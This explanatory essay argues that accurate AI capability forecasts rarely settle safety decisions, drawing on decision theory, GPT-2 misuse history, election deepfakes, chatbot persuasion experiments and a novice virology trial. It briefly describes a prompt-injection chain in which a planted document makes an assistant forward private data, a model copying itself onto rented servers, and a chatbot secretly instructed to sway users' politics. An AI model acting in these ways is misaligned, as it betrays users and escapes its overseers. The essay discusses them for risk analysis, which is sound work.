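# Why accurate AI capability forecasts often fail to tell safety researchers what to do

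## What a capability forecast says and what a safety decision needs

A capability forecast is a prediction of when an AI system will reach a stated level of performance, or how likely it is to do so by a given date. For example, a forecaster in 2022 might have given even odds that a model would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Forecasters survey researchers, extend trends in test scores and computing power, and run betting markets. Some forecasts concern a much more advanced level, such as matching top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. A probability distribution over the date when AI will reach such a level is called a timeline.

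AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. People in the field follow capability forecasts closely because a system cannot do damage with an ability it lacks. A funder wants to know how many years a research project has to produce results, and a company wants to have a safeguard ready before the model that needs it. But they can have a forecast that is accurate to the month and still not know which project to fund or which safeguard to build, because those choices depend on several facts besides when an ability will arrive.

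The word "capability" has a narrow meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". In 2025, for example, several AI systems solved Olympiad problems at gold-medal level under the conditions of that contest. According to the report, the effect of a given level of ability on society also depends on where people deploy the systems, how they use them and how others respond.

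### From ability to decision

A capability forecast covers what an AI system will be able to do. To make a safety decision, someone with the power to act also needs to know how that ability will be used, what harm the use will cause, and which intervention would reduce the harm. That knowledge has to come from other sources.

Whether a dangerous ability leads to harm depends on whether it is used. Misuse requires a person who wants to do the harmful thing, has access to the model and prefers it to other means. When the danger is the system's own conduct, the risk depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it is able to do. A model that can write a persuasive lie might do so in one of every ten conversations or in none, and its score on a writing test would be the same in both cases.

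Researchers know much less about propensities than about capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that evaluators have concentrated on capabilities, and that the usual indicators of propensity are only averages of some bias or tendency. Propensities are hard to measure partly because the standard mathematical model of ability, which comes from educational testing, doesn't suit them. It assumes that the chance of success rises the more a test-taker's ability exceeds a question's difficulty, so more ability is always better. But an AI model can have too little or too much of a tendency such as caution. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore scores each response against an interval with a lower and an upper bound. Its procedure also shifts an AI model along a scale from −3 to +3 by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator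 writes. Earlier work with this method had scoring guides for just four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). Capability forecasters can extrapolate from years of scores on common tests, but researchers are still building a common scale for propensities, and changing a model's instructions can change the propensity being forecast.

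The step from use to harm requires a threat model, an account of how an AI ability would lead, step by step, to a particular harm, including the actors and obstacles involved. For misuse, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers which abilities the system has, what kinds of people might exploit them, what those people would do and how much damage to expect. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which borrows its method from nuclear power and aerospace, gives an example in which an AI assistant can add outside documents to its reference material. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant files the document, retrieves it later while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and forwards private data to a stranger. A forecast that assistants will soon manage their own reference material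 helps assess the first step. But the harm also depends on whether a filter catches the document and whether the assistant has permission to send anything outside the company, which the forecast doesn't cover.

One can put rough numbers on such a chain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite a formula from that same framework:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

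Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that the capability will exist by next year. If the capability would then have a 1 in 100 chance of being misused, and misuse would lead to harm 1 time in 10, the chance of harm is 0.09 per cent. If the two later chances are both one half, it is 22.5 per cent. The same forecast can therefore accompany risks that differ by a factor of 250, while certainty about the capability would raise either figure by only a ninth. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues prefer a finer breakdown of risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each tactic the attack requires, and the damage when it succeeds. They complain that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies set thresholds for what models can do but none for the risk itself.

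*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from a baseline, the level of risk with little or no AI, because people could already do a good deal of harm without it. Uplift is how much access to AI raises people's success at a task compared with the tools they already have. The paper recommends three arms in every experiment: people working with search engines and ordinary documentation, people who also have the AI, and the AI working alone. The uplift ratio is the performance of the assisted people divided by that of the unassisted, so a ratio of 1 means that the AI added nothing. If no unassisted person can do the task, the ratio is infinite, and the researchers treat that as a flag for the highest scrutiny. A benchmark score comes from the AI-alone arm, so it includes no comparison with what people could do anyway. The uplift ratio, in turn, omits absolute success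 rates. An uplift of 5 could be a rise from 1 to 5 per cent or from 10 to 50 per cent, and a government would probably respond to them differently.

Understanding how a real harm would come about narrows the choice of intervention but doesn't settle it. An intervention is an action meant to reduce a risk, such as a safeguard, a law, a research programme or a delay. Under DeepMind's approach, evaluations of dangerous capabilities show whether a model needs protections, and a separate test, red teaming, shows whether the protections suffice by having testers attack the protected system. There is less evidence about interventions outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures to make society more resilient, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, keeping backups offline and stockpiling vaccines, but finds little concrete evidence on how well they work against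 AI-related threats.

Somebody must also be in a position to act. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal power it would have to shut the servers down. Governments can work on these questions without knowing when such a model will arrive. In a small pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 government abilities on their list against a range of scenarios, and judged that most of the 13 would not be usable in time without preparation. They treat the individual ratings as tentative because each had at most two raters. They argue that governments make so little use of existing predictions and threat models because nothing turns them into statements of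 what a government must be able to do.

Britain's experience with pandemics, which Mengesha and colleagues also recount, is the nearest thing to a natural test. Pandemic influenza headed the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and a pandemic then came. But planners had prepared for influenza and had not allowed for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, so much of the preparation did not fit. The register did well as a forecast of a broad class of event, but the people who relied on it could not learn from it how the harm would spread or what would stop it.

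### Seeing an action and choosing it

To choose an intervention, researchers need the probability of an outcome if they intervene, but capability forecasts seldom include that probability. It can differ from the probability of the outcome given an observation. Suppose the probability of rain in a town is 30 per cent on an average day and 80 per cent when the barometer reads low. If somebody pushes the needle down by hand, the probability of rain is still 30 per cent, because the needle has no effect on the weather.

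*Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) uses a barometer to explain the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. P(rain | low) is the probability of rain when you find the needle low, and P(rain | do(low)) is the probability when you set it low. The paper wrongly gives the second probability as zero; forcing the needle down leaves the ordinary chance of rain. A conditional forecast, like the first probability, tells you how likely one event is if another happens. A causal forecast, like the second, predicts what would happen if someone chose a given action.

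A forecast conditional on safeguards can suggest the opposite of what the safeguards do. If companies put their strictest safeguards on their most dangerous models, serious incidents might be more common among heavily protected models than among lightly protected ones. An accurate conditional forecast would then show a higher chance of an incident given strict safeguards, and a company that treated it as advice would remove them, even if they reduced the risk. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) makes the same point about public health. Heart disease may be associated with eating foods high in cholesterol, but banning those foods is worthwhile only if eating less of them reduces the disease, which the association alone cannot establish.

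Most capability forecasts give the probability of an outcome without reference to any action. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that a decision-maker who hears of a 20 per cent chance therefore learns little about whether any course of action would change it. Making the forecast conditional on an action does not fully solve this problem. Even prediction markets on decisions, where traders bet on an outcome assuming that someone makes a particular choice, produce conditional probabilities, and reading these as causal requires a further argument.

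### Accuracy and usefulness

The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a weather forecast can be good. Consistency is how closely the forecast matches what the forecaster believes, quality is how closely it matches what then happens, and value is how much decision-makers benefit from using it.

A forecast's quality does not determine its value. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization body, gives a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of high quality and little value. Its example of the reverse is a computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts every one in the wrong place. The forecast is poor by most standard scores, but it might be very useful to a forecaster drafting a public warning for the region.

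*Predictability past predictability present*, also about the weather, says a forecast's value depends on both the information in it and our ability to take some mitigating action. ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, describes a user who would lose an amount L if, say, the temperature dropped below freezing, and who can take precautions at a cost C. If the probability of frost is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so a user who wants the lowest average cost takes precautions whenever p is greater than C/L. A fruit grower with 10,000 at stake and precautions that cost 1,000 should act at any probability above 10 per cent. A change in tonight's forecast from 30 to 60 per cent may be a great improvement in meteorology, but the grower takes precautions either way.

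Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy. Participants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call these tournaments "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts" of threats to humanity's survival. The criticism comes from within the field, since Tetlock's earlier work did much to establish such tournaments. They write that policymakers want to know what to do right now, and that there would be little to celebrate in predicting a disaster that somebody could have averted.

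### The worth of knowing the date

Decision theory has a way to put a number on usefulness. Ronald Howard, an American engineer and decision analyst, set it out in 1966 in a paper called *Information Value Theory*. He considered a company that is bidding for a building contract, where the lowest sealed bid wins, and asked how much it should pay to find out the lowest rival bid in advance. His answer was the difference between two averages: the profit the company can expect if it chooses its bid after learning the rival's, and the profit it can expect from the best bid it could make in ignorance. In symbols, with actions a, a possible finding x and a payoff V,

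value of information = E[ max over a of E(V | a, x) ] − max over a of E(V | a)

One term averages the results of choosing the best action for each value of x, and the other is the result of the single action that does best on average. If the same action is best for every value of x, the two terms are equal and the information has no value. A forecast is decision-relevant when some plausible result would change what the decision-maker does.

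Suppose a funder can pay for one of two safety programmes (the numbers here are invented). Programme A yields 40 units of benefit whatever happens. Programme B is a long research effort that yields 200 units if its method works and a certain dangerous capability arrives late enough for the work to finish, and nothing otherwise. The funder puts the chance of late arrival at 0.8 and the chance that the method works at 0.3, and treats the two as independent. B then yields 200 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 48 units on average, which is more than A's 40, so a funder who learns nothing more chooses B.

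Suppose the funder could first learn for certain whether the capability will arrive late. If it will, B is worth 200 × 0.3 = 60 and the funder stays with B. If it will arrive early, the funder switches to A and gets 40. The average is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56, a gain of 8. Learning instead whether the method works gives an average of 0.3 × 160 + 0.7 × 40 = 76, a gain of 28. In both cases, the funder gains only on learning that B would fail, because the funder then switches to A and gets 40 instead of nothing. The chance of learning this is 20% when the funder asks about the date and 70% when the funder asks about the method.

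| What the funder learns before choosing | Late arrival 0.8, method works 0.3 | Late arrival 0.3, method works 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 48 |
| Whether the capability arrives late | 56 (gain 8) | 76 (gain 28) |
| Whether the method works | 76 (gain 28) | 56 (gain 8) |
| Both | 78.4 (gain 30.4) | 78.4 (gain 30.4) |

The right-hand column swaps the two probabilities, which also swaps the gains. A funder who is fairly confident of the method but doubtful about the time left should pay for a forecast of the date. The better choice depends on which uncertainty is more likely to make the funder spend money in the wrong place, so the calculation doesn't support a general rule that timelines are useless or that research into methods always teaches more.

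Real forecasts shift probabilities rather than deliver certainty. With the method's chances at 0.3, B is worth 60 times the probability of late arrival, so it beats A whenever that probability is above 2/3. Suppose the funder, who starts at 0.8, consults a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 70 per cent predictions come true 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other figure. Half the time the forecaster will answer 0.7, which makes B worth 42, and half the time 0.9, which makes it worth 54. The funder picks B after either answer, and the average is 48, the same as with no forecast, so the forecast is worth nothing here.

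The calibrated forecast is still more accurate than a constant answer of 0.8. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The constant answer scores 0.16 in this case and the calibrated forecaster scores 0.15, so a tournament would rightly rank the forecaster higher. A sharper forecaster who answered 0.6 or 1.0 with equal frequency would score 0.12. That forecast would also cross the threshold of 2/3, which makes it worth 2 units to the funder. A pilot study that moved the method's chances by only ten points, from 0.3 to either 0.2 or 0.4, would be worth 4 units, because B requires a method with a better than one in four chance and the lower result is below that.

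These values apply to one funder choosing between two options. Another funder, whose dependable programme is worth 45, would choose B only if the probability of late arrival were above 0.75, so the forecaster who answers 0.7 or 0.9 gives that funder a gain of 1.5. Publishing a forecast to many readers may therefore do some good even if most of them don't change their plans. A forecast might also prompt someone to devise a third programme, which a calculation over A and B doesn't include.

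Forecasting the date may also take only a few weeks of a forecaster's time, while learning whether a research method works may require carrying out a large part of the research. If finding out whether the method works costs the funder 25 units, the net gain is 3, which is less than the 8 gained from a free and conclusive answer about the date.

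## AI text, images and persuasion, 2019 to 2026

Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that correctly foreseeing recent AI progress had not done much to help him and his colleagues prepare. They had been highly confident that AI systems would get much better at language and at making images between 2020 and 2022, because they knew of projects under way at OpenAI and elsewhere. By 2022 OpenAI had DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and Google had a large language model called PaLM.

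Most of the work remained to be done, and Brundage judged that better predictions of scores on language and image tests would have made only some of it go more smoothly. Someone had to examine each system's abilities and risks, some of which he thought nobody could have anticipated. Organisations had to coordinate with one another, and people who had ignored the earlier forecasts had to learn that there was a problem. People with a stake in the outcome also had to take part at several points.

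Brundage connected this experience to a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, a government can still change its course but doesn't know enough about the harm to choose well. By the time the harm is plain, people depend on the technology and changing it is hard. Collingridge recommended proceeding in reversible steps. Forecasters propose gathering the information early instead. Brundage saw some merit in that, but a date is a small part of the information. A government that knew in 2020 that fluent machine-written text was two years away would still not have known whether to prepare for propaganda, spam or cheating in schools.

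His account is one insider's recollection, and he used it to argue more broadly that most useful actions don't depend on timelines. But OpenAI left a public record of how it expected people to use its language models and what it did in response.

### GPT-2 and its expected misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI therefore withheld the full model and released a much smaller one. It knew that other researchers could reproduce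 the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

Outside partners studied the threat during those nine months. At Cornell University, researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the next largest. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but judged that too low to rely on by itself. The partners had shown that extremists could misuse the model, but by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

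*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) soon gave firmer support to the forecast of further progress. It measured how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, changes with the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. The loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts it by about the same percentage. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and researchers could extend them to models that nobody had yet built. But nobody could use these trends in loss to predict how many people would use a model for fraud.

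OpenAI began to learn how people misused its language models after June 2020, when it gave outside developers access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3. The company's early rules and monitoring had concentrated on dangers such as misleading political content. It also found people using the model to write spam for dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies, which it had considered much less in its risk assessments.

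One safeguard failed because of a mistaken threat model. OpenAI capped the length of the text GPT-3 would produce because people in earlier influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then indicated that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to believe that short posts boosting misleading material might be the greater risk. It had foreseen the ability to write long, fluent articles but misjudged which kind of text would be most useful to a propagandist.

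Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the GPT-2 episode five years later in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that all the misuses on the list had happened, but mostly much later, with far better systems, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use so far was producing low-grade content to make money, which the list had left out. He traced part of the error to the attacker he and his colleagues had imagined, a malicious organisation with OpenAI's skills and resources. Few such organisations exist, and misuse spread only when simple interfaces let anyone use the technology.

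People have used AI for propaganda, as OpenAI feared. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that people in Russia were using to promote a self-described expert community based in Israel. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that such operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. In one case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the popularity of the accounts that posted the material probably did more to attract readers than the use of AI did. A platform that removes those accounts may therefore achieve more than a developer that makes its model worse at writing propaganda.

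### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In 2024, countries with about half the world's population held national elections, which publicly tested forecasts about AI images and voices. In January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and many commentators expected deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio of real people) to disrupt the voting. The technology was already in use that month, when an automated phone call imitating President Biden's voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary.

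Researchers who counted cases after the 2024 elections found much less disruption than the warnings had suggested. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in those elections from a database kept by the magazine *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For the deceptive ones, they estimated that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. AI added little because people who wanted to mislead voters could already mislabel photographs or use ordinary editing software. The Alan Turing Institute in London identified 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election campaign and found no evidence that they had affected the result.

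Counts of known cases miss material that spreads through private messages, and they don't measure its effect on votes. Precautions may also have prevented some harm, making the warnings look exaggerated. In February 2024, a group of large technology companies agreed to work together against deceptive AI content in elections. That same month, within weeks of the New Hampshire call, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that the existing law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. The ruling was a narrow response to a particular harm, much as Collingridge recommended, and it didn't require a forecast of when voice imitation would become perfect.

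### Persuasion by chatbot

Chatbots that argue with voters raise a different concern from fake news articles or recordings. Around 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached general intelligence (Krywko 2025, *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*). Earlier research suggested that language models were no more persuasive than ordinary campaign methods. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

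*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test, which was led from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

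The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
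| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words in under a second. Under that limit, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved, more so than the number of accurate claims did.

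The AI also outperformed professional canvassers in an experiment where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. However, among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

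So Altman's forecast had come true, at least for text conversations with strangers. But these participants had agreed to a persuasive conversation and were paid for it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change the views of people who were using it for other things. They built a service resembling ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried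 to change their minds.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The uncertainty range for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

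Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot had few chances to attempt it. The researchers had chosen basic income because it touches on work, money and AI, and after the first five weeks they added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. Among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Covert mentions were also short, at about 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation, which fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that persuasion depends on the volume of claims.

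### One ability, two kinds of precaution

It matters which kind of persuasion one is trying to prevent, as some rough arithmetic shows. If a company used its control of a popular chatbot to covertly shift the opinions of a million users by 1 point on average, it would gain 10,000 supporters. A campaign whose open conversations moved people by 21 points would have to find about 48,000 people willing to talk to gain the same number.

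Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits to guard against covert persuasion by the company. Such persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so an auditor who sends it the same prompts over time can detect a political slant that no single user would notice. Customers are a weaker check, since people in the covert group rated the service as only slightly more biased and were only slightly less willing to recommend it. The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers gave the models restrained instructions and did not train them to be more persuasive. It also tested only one issue. A general slant to the left or right might influence users on many issues, but it would give auditors more answers to examine.

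An audit of popular chatbots would not stop the campaign, which can run its own bot with its own instructions. Controls on access to people, such as identity checks on messaging services and limits on automated political texts, are more promising. Labels are another option, but *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not change how persuasive they were, although most participants believed the labels. The messages were written, and a label might work differently in a conversation.

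Limits on length had done little about the misuse of GPT-3, but they look more useful against a bot that wins arguments by writing more. In the debating experiments, combining short messages with slow replies removed the AI's lead. The AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater, though, and a campaign could run thousands of copies at once. A forecast that AI would out-argue champions by 2026 would have been correct, but a regulator who believed it would still have had to choose between auditing chatbots and policing messaging services.

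### What early warning achieved

OpenAI used its forecasts. It withheld GPT-2, studied influence operations and wrote rules against them, but its cap on text length still addressed the wrong danger. Closer attention to the scaling laws would not have corrected that mistake, though a closer study of how propagandists work might have. Governments and other organisations could plausibly have benefited from using the forecasts, since Brundage complained that many people had ignored them.

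Clark suspects that acting early also backfired, because the slow release of GPT-2 provoked other groups into building and publishing similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. Withholding the model could not have worked for long, since the cost of training one like it fell, by his estimate, from about $50,000 in 2019 to $250 five years later.

The warning was still useful, because the staged release gave outside researchers time to test GPT-2's potential for propaganda and OpenAI time to build a detector before the full model was public. OpenAI first designed its monitoring of GPT-3 around the misuses it expected, but could adapt it when different ones appeared. Brundage himself thought early work on timelines had been worth doing because it persuaded people to take advanced AI seriously. These benefits came from a rough expectation that better systems were on the way, and a more exact date would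 have added little.

The 2019 announcement also urged governments to track AI systems' abilities and effects on society. Clark still considered that good advice in 2024, though he had lost confidence in much of the rest. One example of such tracking is the UK AI Security Institute's part in the debating experiments. Velez and colleagues want such evaluations to also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, which a contest between an AI and a debater cannot show.

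## Virology tests and a laboratory trial with novices

Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could help people with little training make a dangerous virus. A chatbot can explain why a virology experiment failed, but a person still has to repeat the experiment by hand. The quality of its answers is therefore a weaker guide to the potential harm than it is in political persuasion, where the chatbot changes voters' minds itself. By 2026, researchers could compare AI models' scores on virology questions with what untrained people had managed in a real laboratory.

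The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a person or a model can troubleshoot complex virology procedures. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out all the true ones. Someone guessing would be right about 1 time in 16 with four statements and 1 in 1,000 with ten. Virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI or a colleague. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they averaged 22 per cent. In April 2025, the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* reported that OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94 per cent of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

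The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives similar results from other tests. Models overtook biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions in early 2024 and began to write workable instructions for experiments late that year. By 2025, the best models were up to 90 per cent better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

As long as models did worse than experts on these tests, a company could cite the gap as evidence that its model added little danger. Luca Righetti of METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that the tests could no longer rule out risk once models had passed the experts. But a high score did not show that the risk was large, because nobody knew how much a novice could do with such a model in a laboratory.

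### The Active Site trial

Righetti helped to run an experiment on that question at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the experiment's 153 participants, who were mostly undergraduates and had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Both groups had received four hours of training in using AI.

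The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five with the internet alone (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

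The researchers had planned the trial around completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but only 6.6 per cent of the internet group finished. At that rate, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12 per cent. They had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17 per cent.

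The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual threshold, but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people in the AI group had completed the step. Some of that progress might have turned into finished tasks if the trial had lasted longer than eight weeks.

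Because the data were sparse, the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model that accounted for task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. Still, it makes a very large effect unlikely for novices using the AI models of mid-2025.

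The participants' behaviour helps explain why the models' expert-level test scores did not lead to similar success for novices in the laboratory. Experts write the questions in tests like the Virology Capabilities Test, and they use technical terms and supply the relevant details. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so lack of use can't be the whole explanation. Over the weeks, people with AI came to find it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

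### Forecasts of the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report their answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Would finish with internet alone | Would finish with AI |
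|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, even though they knew the most about the work. The researchers call the comparison between groups noisy because each group had so few people, but the superforecasters also did better when the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers.

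The virologists mainly misjudged how much novices could do unaided. Dividing the second column by the first gives an uplift of 1.33 for the virologists, 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole group. In Hong and colleagues' statistical model, the uplift on the three core tasks is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists' near-perfect match may well be luck, but a forecaster can misjudge how often novices succeed and still be about right on how much AI helps them. Anyone deciding how tightly to restrict a model needs both the success rate and the uplift.

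### From the laboratory to an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked each forecaster for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 per cent. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and answered again. The median fell to 0.2 per cent; 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

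That is a fall of about a third, so the forecasters treated the trial as relevant. But they cut their estimates of what novices could achieve in a laboratory notably more than their estimates of an outbreak. Even if a novice can make a virus, 100,000 deaths would also require somebody to want that outcome, obtain the materials, choose a dangerous virus and release it without being stopped. The trial measured none of these conditions.

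The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions give a rough idea of how much weight they put on novices' skill. Their median for outbreak risk was 0.3 per cent if a repeat of the trial found 5 per cent of the AI group succeeding, 0.7 per cent if it found 25 per cent, and 1.3 per cent if it found 50 per cent. A simple formula comes close to all three:

outbreak risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × (share of novices who succeed)

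When 5 per cent of novices succeed, the second term is 0.1 points, a third of the total. On this reading, the forecasters attributed most of the present risk to routes that don't depend on novices' laboratory skill, such as accidents or misuse by trained scientists. The formula fits group medians, and individual forecasters may have reasoned differently.

Whether a change from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent matters depends on the decision. Suppose an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and a government is considering a safeguard that would remove a tenth of the risk in 2028. The safeguard is worth $300 million at the higher estimate and $200 million at the lower one. If it costs less than $200 million, it is worth buying at either estimate, and the trial would change the government's choice only if it costs between $200 million and $300 million.

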